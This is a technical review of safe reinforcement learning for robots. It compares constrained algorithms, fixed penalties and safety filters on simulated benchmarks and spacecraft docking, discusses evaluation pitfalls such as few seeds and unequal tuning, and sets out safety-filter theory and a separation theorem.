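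PPO-Sauté mostly behaves like plain PPO. It met the cost limit on six of the 24 tasks. Plain PPO also met it on three of these, and the other three are the three levels of the arm task. On the easiest Goal task, PPO-Sauté had a return of 33.9 and a cost of 94, against 36.6 and 100 for plain PPO. Its settings are part of the reason, but no tested value solved the problem on that task. With a heavier penalty for exceeding the cost budget, or a different discount on the budget, the robot either still ignored the hazards or avoided them and had a negative return.

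### The price in return

An agent that does nothing can score well on the number of safe tasks, so that number has to be read together with the return. The results for the easiest level are below, with the average cost in brackets.

| Task | Plain PPO | Fixed penalty | PPO-Lagrangian | Highest safe return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 36.6 (100.4) | 27.1 (10.2) | 34.3 (24.9) | 34.3, PPO-Lagrangian |
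| Push a block | 64.5 (227.7) | 26.9 (150.8) | 26.6 (17.6) | 64.3, FOCOPS |
| Drive in a circle | 127.0 (45.0) | 103.8 (11.9) | 89.9 (25.3) | 114.5, CRPO |
| Arm reaching a target | 205.9 (84.8) | 82.6 (19.8) | 100.2 (23.9) | 176.6, PPO-Sauté |
| Walk with feet lifted | 16.8 (59.5) | 8.6 (23.0) | 15.5 (9.6) | 16.6, P3O |
| Humanoid speed limit | 5,376 (1,153) | 2,221 (1.0) | 2,443 (12.0) | 2,443, PPO-Lagrangian |
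| Walk between hazards | 8,262 (15.0) | 7,164 (7.8) | 8,974 (16.6) | 9,137, P3O |
| Humanoid, low ceiling | 5,230 (20.2) | 3,874 (15.0) | 2,793 (6.4) | 5,230, plain PPO |

Plain PPO broke the limit on the first six tasks. On five of these, the best safe algorithm lost little return, keeping between 86% and almost 100% of plain PPO's. In one recorded episode of the Goal task, plain PPO drove straight through hazards and reached 33 goals, while CRPO steered around most of them and reached 31. On the remaining task, a humanoid with a speed limit, the best safe algorithm kept only 45% of the return because the humanoid is rewarded for moving fast.

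These percentages overstate how well constrained training would do in practice, because the best algorithm varied by task and a designer would have to try several to find it. A designer who used only PPO-Lagrangian, the safest algorithm overall, would have kept 41% of the return on the pushing task and 49% on the arm task.

The fixed penalty did better than its single win suggests. On the easiest level it met the limit as often as PPO-Lagrangian, and on the circle task it had a higher return and a lower cost. It failed badly on the pushing task, with a cost of 151, and on most of the harder tasks. But its weight was 1 on every task, and the tests of alternative safety settings covered five of the six constrained algorithms but not the penalty. The results show that one weight does not suit all 24 tasks, which is the practical argument for an adjustable multiplier, but they do not show how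 a weight chosen for each task would perform.

On the hardest level, some algorithms met the safety limit but got little reward. In one task, the six-legged robot must walk on only its two middle feet. P3O had the highest return of the constrained algorithms that met the limit, but it scored only 0.1, compared with 15.6 for plain PPO. The others that met the limit scored 0.0. PPO-Lagrangian met the limit on all eight tasks at this level, but it scored 7.0 on the Goal task, where P3O scored 56.0 and also met the limit.

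Plain PPO earned only 25.7 on that task, with a cost of 193. An unconstrained agent can use every policy that a constraint permits, so a limit can never raise the best achievable return. Plain PPO earned less because it had not found a good policy, as P3O had. The gap was wider on the middle level, where FOCOPS earned 73.3 and plain PPO earned 30.0. Ordinary training settings make differences this large elsewhere too. When Tomilin and colleagues tightened the bound on PPO's policy updates, PPO-Lagrangian's return on the easiest pushing task rose from 25 to 81 at the same cost, which is more than plain PPO earned in the main comparison.

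The last two rows of the table do not test the trade-off between return and safety, because plain PPO stayed within the limit. Tomilin and colleagues conclude that the limit does not bind there, but that depends on the algorithm. When they ran SAC (soft actor-critic), a standard unconstrained algorithm that reuses stored experience, on the low-ceiling task, it broke the limit that plain PPO had met. A baseline may meet the limit only because it has not learned to exploit the unsafe behaviour.

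They also varied the limit for PPO-Lagrangian. Return fell much more when they tightened the limit from 25 to 15 than it rose when they relaxed the limit from 25 to 35, as the theory of mixed policies predicts.

### Costs during training and rare disasters

For the easiest level, Tomilin and colleagues also measured how far four of the constrained algorithms exceeded the limit while they were learning. Their measure of cumulative violation is

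$$\text{CumViol} = \frac{1}{d\,(T_1 - T_0)} \int_{T_0}^{T_1} \max\big(C(t) - d,\; 0\big)\, dt$$

where *C*(*t*) is the average episode cost after *t* training steps, *d* is the limit, and training runs from *T*₀ to *T*₁. If the cost is 75 for the first fifth of training and 25 afterwards, the excess is 50 for a fifth of the time. That averages 10, or 0.4 of the limit.

None of the four algorithms exceeded the limit on the two tasks where plain PPO had stayed within it. P3O learned fastest on average, but it had the largest violations on every task where violations occurred, except the circle task. On the humanoid task with a speed limit, its average excess was larger than the limit itself. On every task where PPO-PID or PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit, PPO-PID exceeded it less, as Stooke and colleagues intended. All four algorithms noticeably exceeded the limit on the pushing and circle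 tasks.

Results from only a few seeds can also be misleading. The researchers ran each algorithm with 20 seeds and measured the uncertainty in the average score. The half-width of the 95% confidence interval was about 90% of the average with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree. Small differences in older benchmark tables based on only a few seeds may therefore be noise.

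An average over seeds can also hide an unsafe policy. If nine runs end with a cost of 20 and the tenth with a cost of 65, the average is 24.5 and the algorithm counts as safe, but the tenth policy would far exceed the limit if deployed.

Rare disasters are harder to detect. CRAX evaluates each final policy over 128 episodes. The robot in the earlier example has 2,500 unsafe steps in 1% of its episodes and none in the rest. There is a 28% chance that 128 episodes contain no disaster, and a 36% chance that they contain exactly one, which gives an average of about 20 unsafe steps per episode. The robot would therefore pass as safe nearly two times in three.

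Tomilin and colleagues also replaced the robot's distance sensors with camera images. On five of the eight tasks, no algorithm they tried, including plain PPO, learned anything useful. On the other three, returns fell and the constrained algorithms no longer reliably met the limit. The main results depend on sensors that detect hazards accurately, which a robot outside a simulator may not have.

### A very large gain and a baseline that was already safe

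One of the largest reported gains comes from SEditor, which Yu, Xu and Zhang introduced in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy* (2022). One network proposes an action for the task, and another learns to edit it so that it causes fewer violations. On some tasks SEditor's violation rate was up to 200 times lower than that of an unconstrained method with a similar return. The similar return means that the robot could avoid nearly all violations on those tasks with almost no loss in performance, as on several of the easy CRAX tasks. The unconstrained method was not trained to avoid violations, and a modest penalty might have been enough to make it do so.

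*Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite case. It compares ordinary SAC with SAC inside a safety layer, using 15 seeds. The tasks were playing air hockey with a simulated arm, controlled through either its speed or its acceleration, and following a target around an obstacle with a drone. The layer uses a known model of the robot and a formula for each constraint, so it is a filter in the loop rather than an algorithm with a cost limit.

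An earlier version of the layer shrank every movement towards or away from a nearby boundary, which made it hard for the robot to leave once it was close. The new version checks each boundary and reduces only the part of the proposed movement that would bring the robot closer to it. With this change, the robot learned faster on most tasks, usually with no more violations than before.

SAC's final policy still broke the constraints on the drone task and on air hockey controlled through acceleration, and it performed better as a result. When SAC controlled the arm's speed, its final policy was safe, so the layer could improve safety only during training, when it kept the arm safe throughout. On a harder version with a full-sized industrial arm, SAC did not learn to play without information about the constraints, so the layer made the task learnable. The layer also allowed a few small violations,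 because its model left out the arm's motor torques and low-level controller.

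## Controlled comparisons with equal tuning, and why the gains shrink

Many of the largest gains in the benchmarks came from comparisons with agents that had no reason to avoid hazards. A fairer comparison gives the ordinary method a safety signal, the same starting positions and the same amount of tuning. When Hamilton and colleagues tried to replicate published studies of safe reinforcement learning from the original code, they found comparisons that made the problem easier for the safe method. Once they accounted for this, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

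They describe three faults:

- Only the safe agents started from a restricted set of positions, while the ordinary agents had to learn from a wider range. A pendulum that always starts nearly upright is easier to balance than one that may start close to its limit.
- The simulation continued after an accident that would be final in reality, so the ordinary agents had to learn what to do after a crash as well as how to do the task.
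- The researchers tuned the settings of the safe method and left those of the ordinary method at a baseline.

Many studies also reported results from only one seed. Hamilton and colleagues do not name the studies or give figures for the replications, so it is hard to tell how widely the finding applies. Their own experiments avoid these faults and are better evidence.

### Penalties and filters under equal conditions

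Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents, using ten random seeds for each of 88 combinations of task, algorithm, filter and training arrangement. One task was balancing a pendulum. The others were two- and three-dimensional versions of a spacecraft docking problem, in which a small craft starts 100 to 150 metres from a larger one and must come within 20 metres of it at less than 0.2 metres per second. The small craft must also obey a speed limit that falls from about 0.4 metres per second at 100 metres to 0.24 at 20 metres.

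Every docking agent earned reward for getting closer, plus 1 for docking, and lost 1 for arriving too fast, drifting away or running out of time. Agents trained with a penalty also lost at least 0.1 for each step above the speed limit. The study compared five training setups: reward only, a penalty without a filter, a filter without a penalty, a filter with a penalty, and a filter whose corrected actions went into the training data. None used a constrained algorithm with a cost limit, so the study only compares fixed penalties with filters used during training.

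Hamilton and colleagues trained policies with PPO and SAC, using the same established settings for each algorithm in every arrangement. They then tested each policy 100 times with the filter on and 100 times with it off.

They used four types of filter. An explicit filter checks whether the craft's state is within a safe region the designer defined in advance, while an implicit filter simulates a backup controller to check whether it could still keep the craft safe. A simplex filter switches to the backup controller at the last moment. An active set invariance filter (ASIF) makes the smallest change to the action that keeps the craft safe. The table gives the PPO agents' docking rates with the filter off and, in brackets, their average number of violations per episode.

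| Task and filter type | Reward only | Penalty, no filter | Filter, no penalty | Filter and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, explicit simplex | 0.47 (132) | 0.68 (1.1) | 0.83 (155) | 0.89 (1.2) |
| 2D, explicit ASIF | 0.37 (126) | 0.69 (1.2) | 0.23 (127) | 0.80 (153) |
| 2D, implicit simplex | 0.27 (144) | 0.93 (1.0) | 0.34 (148) | 0.46 (148) |
| 2D, implicit ASIF | 0.20 (144) | 0.76 (1.0) | 0.19 (115) | 0.77 (156) |
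| 3D, explicit simplex | 0.23 (154) | 0.89 (0.9) | 0.55 (134) | 0.93 (1.0) |
| 3D, explicit ASIF | 0.28 (175) | 0.89 (1.3) | 0.54 (133) | 0.89 (6.0) |
| 3D, implicit simplex | 0.27 (149) | 0.79 (0.9) | 0.44 (152) | 0.92 (1.2) |
| 3D, implicit ASIF | 0.26 (135) | 0.80 (1.3) | 0.00 (90) | 0.00 (78) |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that ordinary training with a penalty was consistently among the best setups. In every row, the penalty alone cut violations by about 99% and raised the docking rate. Agents trained with both a filter and a penalty docked slightly or much more often in six of the eight rows, but in four rows they broke the speed limit more than 75 times per episode when the filter was turned off. Hamilton and colleagues therefore recommend the penalty alone, unless the agent has to stay safe while it learns, in which case they recommend adding the filter.

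The penalty worked partly because the developers of the docking environments had chosen the reward values with PPO in mind. Hamilton and colleagues think this helps explain why SAC struggled. On the 2D task, SAC agents docked in fewer than 6% of test episodes in every configuration. The penalty still made them safer, reducing speed-limit violations from 375 per episode to 18 in one set of runs, but they did not learn to dock.

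### Filter dependence

Filter dependence was clearest in PPO agents trained on the 2D task with an implicit simplex filter and no penalty. They docked in 92% of episodes with the filter on and 34% with it off. Adding a penalty changed these rates to 73% and 46%. On the 3D task, agents trained with the same type of filter and a penalty showed no dependence, docking in 89% of episodes with the filter and 92% without it. Dependence also varied between seeds and was more common with PPO than with SAC.

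Training with a filter can explain only part of the drop. On the same 2D task, agents trained on reward alone, without a filter, docked in 73% of episodes when tested with the filter and in 27% without it. Agents that have never lost reward for speeding do better when a filter slows them down, whether or not they trained with one. The agents trained with a filter but no penalty stayed safe during training without learning to obey the speed limit themselves. With the filter off, they broke it about as often as the reward-only agents.

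Putting the filter's corrected actions into the training data worked worst. PPO agents trained this way never docked without the filter in any of the eight docking settings. In the last row of the table, the filter itself prevented docking by intervening at almost every step. Even agents trained with only a penalty docked in just 3% of episodes with that filter on, compared with 80% without it.

Hamilton and colleagues also conclude that reward design generally matters more than safe exploration (keeping the agent safe while it learns). A filter helped PPO learn from fewer training steps in some cases, but the improvement was much greater when the agent also had a penalty.

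### The best fixed weight against an automatic one

The docking study does not show whether a constrained algorithm would have done better than the penalty. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, come closer by comparing automatically updated multipliers with the best fixed one they could find. They first reported that automatic updates matched or sometimes beat the best fixed multiplier. Their March 2026 revision, *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, concludes that no method is consistently best.

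The revised study covers eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, four with the simple robot and four with running robots that have a speed limit. For each task, Spoor and colleagues trained PPO with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, with ten seeds per multiplier. They then chose the multiplier at which the average cost crossed the limit and compared it with the ordinary multiplier update and the PID update of Stooke and colleagues. In total, they did 2,480 training runs. The table gives the average return on the running tasks, with the average cost in brackets.

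| Robot and cost limit | Fixed multiplier | Ordinary update | PID update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 25 | 1,292 (6.3) | 1,683 (24.5) | 1,444 (26.6) |
| Walker, 25 | 2,669 (3.0) | 3,128 (22.6) | 3,132 (29.8) |
| Half-cheetah, 25 | 2,862 (4.8) | 2,746 (22.3) | 2,965 (16.8) |
| Ant, 25 | −2,602 (0.5) | 3,387 (27.8) | 3,332 (18.6) |
| Hopper, 400 | 1,980 (429) | 1,683 (358) | 1,713 (347) |
| Walker, 400 | 4,334 (410) | 3,400 (382) | 4,089 (418) |
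| Half-cheetah, 400 | 4,089 (284) | 2,940 (315) | 3,366 (387) |
| Ant, 400 | 4,023 (506) | 2,727 (323) | 2,204 (377) |

Among the methods whose average cost met the limit, the ordinary update had the highest return in four of these eight settings, the PID update in three and the fixed multiplier in one. But the fixed multiplier was often poorly chosen. At a limit of 25, its cost was at most a quarter of the limit, so a somewhat smaller multiplier would probably have had a higher return. At a limit of 400, it had the highest return on all four robots but exceeded the limit on three. Results also varied widely between seeds. For the half-cheetah at a limit of 400, the fixed multiplier's return had a standard deviation of 1,972 and its cost had a standard deviation of 428. Even after a search over 25 values, a multiplier expected to meet the limit could miss it by a wide margin.

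In theory, an automatic multiplier cannot beat the right fixed one. Spoor and colleagues attribute the cases where it did to the different paths the two multipliers take during training. A fixed multiplier applies its full weight from the first step, when a heavy penalty can stop an agent from learning the task at all, while an automatic one can fall and rise as the policy changes.

The automatic update also needs far fewer runs. It took ten for each cost limit, while the search took 250 per task, although the search results can serve for any limit. The ten runs do not include tuning the update itself. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation for the software that Spoor and colleagues used, warns that these algorithms are sensitive to the multiplier's starting value and learning rate. Spoor and colleagues tested only one setting of the PID update, with the derivative term switched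 off, so their results do not show how well a well-tuned version would perform.

The fixed multiplier in this study also had an advantage over an ordinary penalty. Spoor and colleagues rescaled each update so that reward and cost had equal influence at a multiplier of 1, which let them search the same range on every task. A designer who subtracts a penalty from the reward has to account for the different scales of reward and cost, and may need to search a much wider range.

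### Safety information already in the baseline

On the 2D docking task, one set of reward-only agents averaged 132 violations per episode, and the matching penalised agents averaged 1.1. A new method that prevented every violation would therefore show an improvement of 132 violations per episode over the reward-only agents but only 1.1 over the penalised agents, even though the method performed equally well in both comparisons.

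Researchers can expose this effect by running separate baselines with reward alone, with episodes that end on failure, and with a penalty whose weight they have tuned. They should also list every reward term that already discourages unsafe behaviour. Even the reward-only docking agents lost reward for arriving too fast, so they had some safety information.

A large gain over the reward-only baseline does not show that a limit is better than a penalty. In *Saute RL* (2022), ordinary training on a Safety Gym task with a small car gave an average return of 2.96 and an average cost of 19.9. A Lagrangian version of TRPO reduced the cost by only 16%, with nearly the same return, and the PID update did not do significantly better even after extensive tuning. The Sauté method reduced the cost to 0.2 with a return of 2.81. The comparison did not include a penalised agent, so it does not show how much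 of that reduction a penalty could have achieved. PPO-Sauté's weak results in CRAX suggest that the gain also depends on the task and the settings.

A constraint has a real advantage when it still beats a penalised baseline after careful tuning. This is most likely when one weight is not enough, for example because the task has several costs with separate limits or the designer expects to change the limit later. Some penalties are less fragile than the simple kind, though. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks*, use a fixed weight of 5 on all six tasks. Their method penalises only predicted future cost above a threshold and then corrects the policy's action if the prediction is still too high.

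### Limits that do not bind

On the pendulum task, the reward falls as the pendulum tilts, so the best policy for reward alone keeps it upright. PPO agents trained without a filter or a penalty earned about 987 out of a possible 1,000 and never failed in testing, and when Hamilton and colleagues switched the filter on, it never intervened. No safety method could therefore have made these finished policies noticeably safer. The loss of future reward after a failure may not have mattered, because the PPO settings list a discount factor of 0, meaning the agent counted only immediate reward.

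Even within a single task, whether a cost limit binds, and how strongly, can depend on where it is set. Spoor and colleagues plotted return against cost for every multiplier they tried. In the circle-driving task, return fell steeply when they pushed the cost below about 20, but allowing a cost above 20 added little. The hopper's return rose steeply up to a cost of about 25, more slowly from 25 to 300, and steeply again after that.

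In theory, when policies can be mixed, each further unit of permitted cost adds no more return than the one before. The hopper's curve does not follow this pattern, so it reflects the policies PPO learned, and perhaps the smoothing Spoor and colleagues applied, rather than the best return the task allows.

A study can check whether a cost limit is binding by training the baseline without the limit and measuring its cost. It is best to use more than one algorithm, since SAC broke a limit in CRAX that PPO had met. Spoor and colleagues also recommend testing each task at more than one limit, such as 20 and 150 for the circle task. A constraint can make a policy much safer with little loss of return when the unconstrained policy's cost is far above the limit and the curve of return against cost is nearly flat between the two. On the circle task, tightening the limit from 150 to 20 should remove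 most of the cost for a small loss of return.

### Unequal tuning

Choosing the best of many settings can create an apparent gain even when the methods are equally good. Suppose a new method has 20 settings, each with a true average return of 20, and the measured averages vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3. The best of the 20 will score about 25.6 on average. An ordinary method of the same quality, tested at one setting, will score about 20. If the researchers retrain the winning setting with fresh seeds, its score should fall to about 20.

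This check does not help when the new settings are better and the ordinary method was never tuned. In that case, each method needs the same number of tuning runs and the same rule for choosing a winner. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes this approach when comparing an adaptive multiplier with a fixed one. It tests eight fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 and discards those large enough to reduce the return by more than a quarter. Among the values whose return is not clearly below the no-penalty return, it picks the one with the lowest violation rate. The largest acceptable value ranged from 1 to 30 across five environments, so a multiplier copied from one environment to another could have been a very weak baseline.

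Differences in settings can even reverse a result. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) added signals from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text description, to PPO-Lagrangian. The method is constrained with or without these signals, so the experiments are relevant to measurement, not to whether constraints help. On a simulated racetrack, 8.0% of the new method's episodes were catastrophes, meaning that their cost was more than four times the limit. The rate was 2.5% for ordinary PPO-Lagrangian with matched settings, but 18.3% for another version with a different starting multiplier and a different number of updates. The new method therefore looks more dangerous than the first baseline and safer than the second. Tetteh and Fleming draw no conclusion about safety from either comparison because they had only two or three runs of each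 baseline.

The same caution applies to new multiplier rules. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, report that existing updates, including PID, still oscillate and break limits because they respond late and are sensitive to their settings. Their alternative uses a more elaborate controller and reduces violations by up to 74%. The older updates are special cases of the new one, so a search over its settings can cover all of them and more. The 74% is a gain over other constrained methods, so it doesn't show how a tuned penalty would perform.

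A gain that remains when the methods are tuned equally is good evidence for a method. If each run is expensive or puts equipment at risk, needing less tuning can also be an advantage, even when the final policies are equally good.

### Differences between seeds

Tetteh and Fleming also compared their method with ordinary PPO-Lagrangian on a driving task in Bullet-Safety-Gym, with six training runs per method and 200 test episodes per run. The catastrophe rate was 13.2% with ordinary PPO-Lagrangian and 12.7% with their method. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from a reduction of 3.1 percentage points to an increase of 1.9, so the experiment does not show that either method is safer. They calculated the interval by resampling training runs rather than episodes. Extra test episodes measure the same six policies more precisely but do not show how another training run would turn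 out.

On another driving simulator, Tetteh and Fleming trained two sets of agents with the same effective configuration, and their catastrophe rates differed by about 7 to 8 percentage points. On the hardest level, the new method's rate was 12.2 points below PPO-Lagrangian's, and the interval, based on ten seeds, excluded zero. But on the four seeds shared by the repeated sets, identical configurations differed by 11.5 points. Tetteh and Fleming therefore trust the direction of the improvement but not its size.

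The docking results contain a similar repetition. Agents trained with only a penalty never used a filter in training, and their results in the table come from tests with the filter off, so their four 2D rows should differ only by chance. Yet their docking rates range from 0.68 to 0.93. Each rate comes from ten seeds, so a gap of 0.2 between two arrangements on this task could be noise. The reduction in violations from more than 120 to about 1 appears in every row and is far too large to be noise.

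Very small samples can make it impossible to establish a difference. With three runs per method, there are 20 ways to divide the six results into two groups of three. Even the clearest possible result, in which every run of one method beats every run of the other, would occur by chance one time in 20. Researchers can measure the noise by training the same configuration twice. A large gain is convincing when it clearly exceeds the gap between those two runs.

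Such a safety gain may still come from the agent doing less. On the hardest driving level, 29% of the new method's episodes had zero cost and almost no return, compared with 5% for PPO-Lagrangian. On the racetrack, no policy completed even one stage of the route, and average cost rose almost in proportion to distance travelled.

### Violations counted only after training

The docking table counts violations only in tests of the finished policies. This favours the penalty, because it leaves out the violations a penalised agent learns from during training, which a working filter would have prevented. Each PPO agent trained on the docking task for just over a million steps. In testing, reward-only agents in one 2D setting broke the limit on about half of their steps. If a penalised agent broke the limit at that rate for the first tenth of training, it would commit about 53,000 violations before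 it learned to dock safely.

Final results alone would, again, not have shown P3O's violations during training in CRAX. Such violations show up in the cost rate over the whole of training, a measure Ray and colleagues recommend. *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks* plots this rate alongside the current policy's cost rate in its comparison of six tasks, although its aim is a safe final policy rather than safe training.

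The docking agents trained in a simulator, where violations cause no physical damage, so the high ranking of the penalised agents is justified. On real equipment, preventing violations during training could be the main benefit of a filter, even if the finished policy is no better than one trained with a penalty.

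## The argument and the theorem for separating safety from the task

A penalty and a cost limit both make safety part of what the policy learns. The alternative is to train the policy for the task alone and enforce safety with a separate filter. Supporters of this approach give four reasons, each of which depends on conditions that a real system may not meet.

When return and safety favour different actions, training one policy for both can produce updates that work against each other, as Zhang, Singh and colleagues argue in *FAITH* (2026). With a filter enforcing safety, the policy only has to maximise return. But the designer must specify the danger precisely enough for a program to check it. This is easy for a circular patch on the floor, whereas Könighofer and colleagues note that for a robot that has to touch people, it is hard even to define safety mathematically.

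A filter also checks every action, so it can exclude rare disasters that a limit on average cost can miss. This takes a usable model of how the robot moves, and the guarantee holds only in the conditions that the model covers. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) argues that a guarantee states the conditions, such as a range of terrain and weather, under which a system will avoid a particular kind of failure. This is its answer to the objection that such guarantees promise an impossible "absolute safety". The check must also finish before the robot needs its next command. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, a filter needs fresh estimates of the robot's state and a fallback for when its own calculation fails. If a robot is moving at 1 metre per second, a position reading that is 0.2 seconds old is 20 centimetres out.

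One filter can serve many policies. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, by Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, points out that the designer can compute the filter once and use it for any number of tasks, as long as the dynamics and the definition of failure stay the same. If the robot has to carry a load that doubles its braking distance, the old filter is no longer valid.

Engineers can also inspect a filter on its own and change it without retraining the policy. If they widen the margin around hazards, the change takes effect at once. The robot remains safe, but it may perform badly because its policy learned under the old margin.

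### How a filter judges an action

An action can make failure unavoidable well before the failure happens. Hsu and colleagues therefore distinguish safe states, from which the robot can still avoid failure for all future time, from states that are merely not yet failures. Suppose the robot is driving straight at a hazard at 1 metre per second, cannot turn in time, and can brake at up to 1 metre per second squared. It needs 0.5 metres to stop, so when it is 0.4 metres from the hazard it is already unsafe, even though it has not hit anything.

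At 0.65 metres it is still safe, and the filter has to check whether it will still be safe a tenth of a second later. If it holds its speed, it will have 0.55 metres left and need 0.5 to stop. If it accelerates fully, it will have 0.545 metres left and need 0.605, so the filter must intervene. The filter can switch to a fallback such as full braking, or choose the closest safe action, here an acceleration of about 0.47. The main kinds of filter differ in how they check whether an action is safe.

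Some filters use a safety value, which measures the worst harm that will follow if the robot takes action *a* now and then acts as safely as it can. Let *h*(*s*) be the harm in state *s*, for example how many metres the robot is inside the hazard, with negative numbers for distances outside it. The safety value then satisfies

$$Q(s,a) = \max\Big\{h(s),\; \min_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big\}$$

where *s*′ is the next state and *a*′ the next action. In the example, holding speed has a value of −0.05, because the robot can stop 5 centimetres short, while accelerating has a value of +0.06. The filter accepts actions whose value is zero or less. Exact calculation of *Q* becomes impractical beyond about six continuous state variables, according to Oh and colleagues. Larger systems use a neural network that learns *Q* from experience, and its estimates carry no guarantee.

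A rollout filter simulates the proposed action and then hands the simulated robot to a fallback controller. It accepts the action if the simulated robot reaches a known safe state, such as a standstill, without failing on the way. Relying on the fallback makes this kind of filter cautious. Suppose the policy is about to steer around a hazard, but braking at any moment in the next second would make the robot hit it. The filter may reject the manoeuvre even though the policy would have completed it safely.

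In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the caution of such filters to testing the fallback instead of the policy. They review two methods. Model predictive shielding tests a single hand-over to the fallback, after one control interval. Gatekeeper tries many hand-over times up to a chosen horizon, so it can accept the manoeuvre once it finds that braking is safe beyond the hazard. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper lets the policy act in every state where model predictive shielding does.

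A control barrier function, *b*, is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. The filter limits how fast *b* may fall:

$$\frac{db}{dt} \ge -\alpha\, b$$

For the robot, *b* can be the distance to the hazard minus the braking distance, a difference of 0.15 metres. With α = 2 per second, *b* may fall by at most 0.3 metres per second. Holding speed would make it fall by 1 metre per second, so the filter makes the robot brake at 0.7 metres per second squared, although holding speed for another tenth of a second would be safe. With α = 10 per second, the filter would let the robot accelerate at up to 0.5 metres per second squared. For many robots, the filter can find the closest permitted action by solving a small optimisation problem. The hard part is finding a function *b* whose limit the motors can always respect. Könighofer and colleagues describe one approach that allows only affine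 functions, which are easy to compute but make the filter overly conservative.

At each step, a predictive filter searches for a short sequence of actions that starts as close as possible to the proposed action and ends in a known safe state, so it does not depend on one fixed fallback. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) applies this idea to cars under any driving policy. It also notes that safety at a system's physical limits often requires a task-specific trade-off between performance and caution, which weakens the claim that one filter suits every task.

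If the environment has a finite model, software can compute in advance which actions are safe in each state and store the result as a shield. Könighofer and colleagues describe this calculation as a game between the agent and its environment. The software marks every failure state, then marks any state in which every action could lead to a marked one, and repeats the second step until there are no more states to mark. In the remaining states, the shield blocks only the actions that could lead to a marked state. Where chance makes complete safety impossible, a probabilistic shield blocks actions that leave too low a probability of staying safe.

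Large environments require long computations and huge tables. One alternative analyses only the next few decisions while the agent is running, but its computing time has no upper bound, so it suits only agents that can safely wait for an answer. For continuous systems in general, the most permissive enforcement is undecidable, so no algorithm can compute it in every case. *Safety with Agency* (2025) also describes filters as computationally challenging to construct for systems with many state variables and complex dynamics.

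### The separation theorem

A small safe set is usually easy to find. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a robot that never moves, which avoids every collision but may dissatisfy some customers. The useful set is the largest one, Ω\*, which contains every state from which some policy can avoid failure forever.

Oh and colleagues build their theorem on this set. Their agent has to maximise its expected discounted return while never entering a failure state, with probability one. In a state *s* within Ω\*, an action is safe if every state that could follow it is also in Ω\*. Write *A*ₛₐ𝒻ₑ(*s*) for the set of these actions. A perfect filter φ takes the state and the proposed action and returns the action to carry out, with two properties:

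- φ(*s*, *a*) is always in *A*ₛₐ𝒻ₑ(*s*);
- φ(*s*, *a*) = *a* whenever *a* is already in *A*ₛₐ𝒻ₑ(*s*).

The perfect filter therefore blocks every unsafe action and no safe ones.

The next step is to treat the filter as part of the environment. In this filtered decision process the agent may propose any action, and the environment responds to the corrected one:

$$P_\phi(s'\mid s,a) = P(s'\mid s,\phi(s,a)), \qquad r_\phi(s,a) = r(s,\phi(s,a))$$

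Here *P* gives the probability of each next state and *r* is the reward. For the learning algorithm, this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with no costs or limits.

The theorem assumes that every training episode starts inside Ω\*, that the dynamics and rewards do not change over time, that rewards are bounded, and that a perfect filter exists and stays fixed. It then has three parts:

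1. Safe learning: whatever the policy proposes during training, the agent never leaves Ω\*.
2. Convergence: an algorithm that converges on ordinary discounted problems with bounded rewards also converges on the filtered one.
3. Optimality: if a policy's return in the filtered process is within ε of the best possible there, then the same policy, run through the same filter, is within ε of the best policy that never fails.

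Learning is safe by the definition of the filter. An algorithm's convergence guarantee still applies because the filtered process is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, although Oh and colleagues note that the algorithm's other conditions, such as sufficient exploration, must also hold with the filter in place.

To prove optimality, we combine any policy in the filtered process with the filter. The combined policy chooses only safe actions and earns the same return in the real environment as the original policy earns in the filtered process. The best filtered return therefore cannot exceed the best safe return.

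Any policy that never fails from any starting state in Ω\* must take only safe actions there, because any other action could lead outside Ω\*, where no policy can be certain of avoiding failure. If one could, adding the states it visits to Ω\* would produce a larger safe set, but Ω\* is the largest. The filter leaves a policy that never fails unchanged, so the policy earns the same return in the filtered process. The best safe return therefore cannot exceed the best filtered return, and the two must be equal.

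Oh and colleagues write the proof in terms of the Bellman equation, which defines the best value *V*(*s*) of a state through the values of the states that follow it. For the two problems, the right-hand sides of that equation are equal:

$$\max_{a}\Big\{ r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big]\Big\} \;=\; \max_{a\,\in\,A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big]\Big\}$$

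On the left, the agent can propose any action, and the filter corrects it before the next state *s*′ follows. On the right, the agent chooses only among safe actions. The filter's outputs are exactly the safe actions, so the two maxima are equal for any *V*. When the discount factor γ is below 1, the equation has a single solution, which is the same for both problems.

Hsu and colleagues had already stated part of this result in 2023, namely that a perfect filter turns a safe decision problem into one in which safety can be ignored. The later theorem extends the idea to learning and adds a convergence result and a guarantee for nearly optimal policies.

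### Limits of the theorem

The theorem compares the filtered policy with the best policy that never fails. That policy may earn less than one allowed a limited number of unsafe steps. In the earlier two-route example, the best policy under a limit of 25 unsafe steps earned 8. If every unsafe step counts as a failure, a perfect filter blocks route A, and the best filtered policy earns 6. The theorem also covers only eventual performance, not how fast the policy learns.

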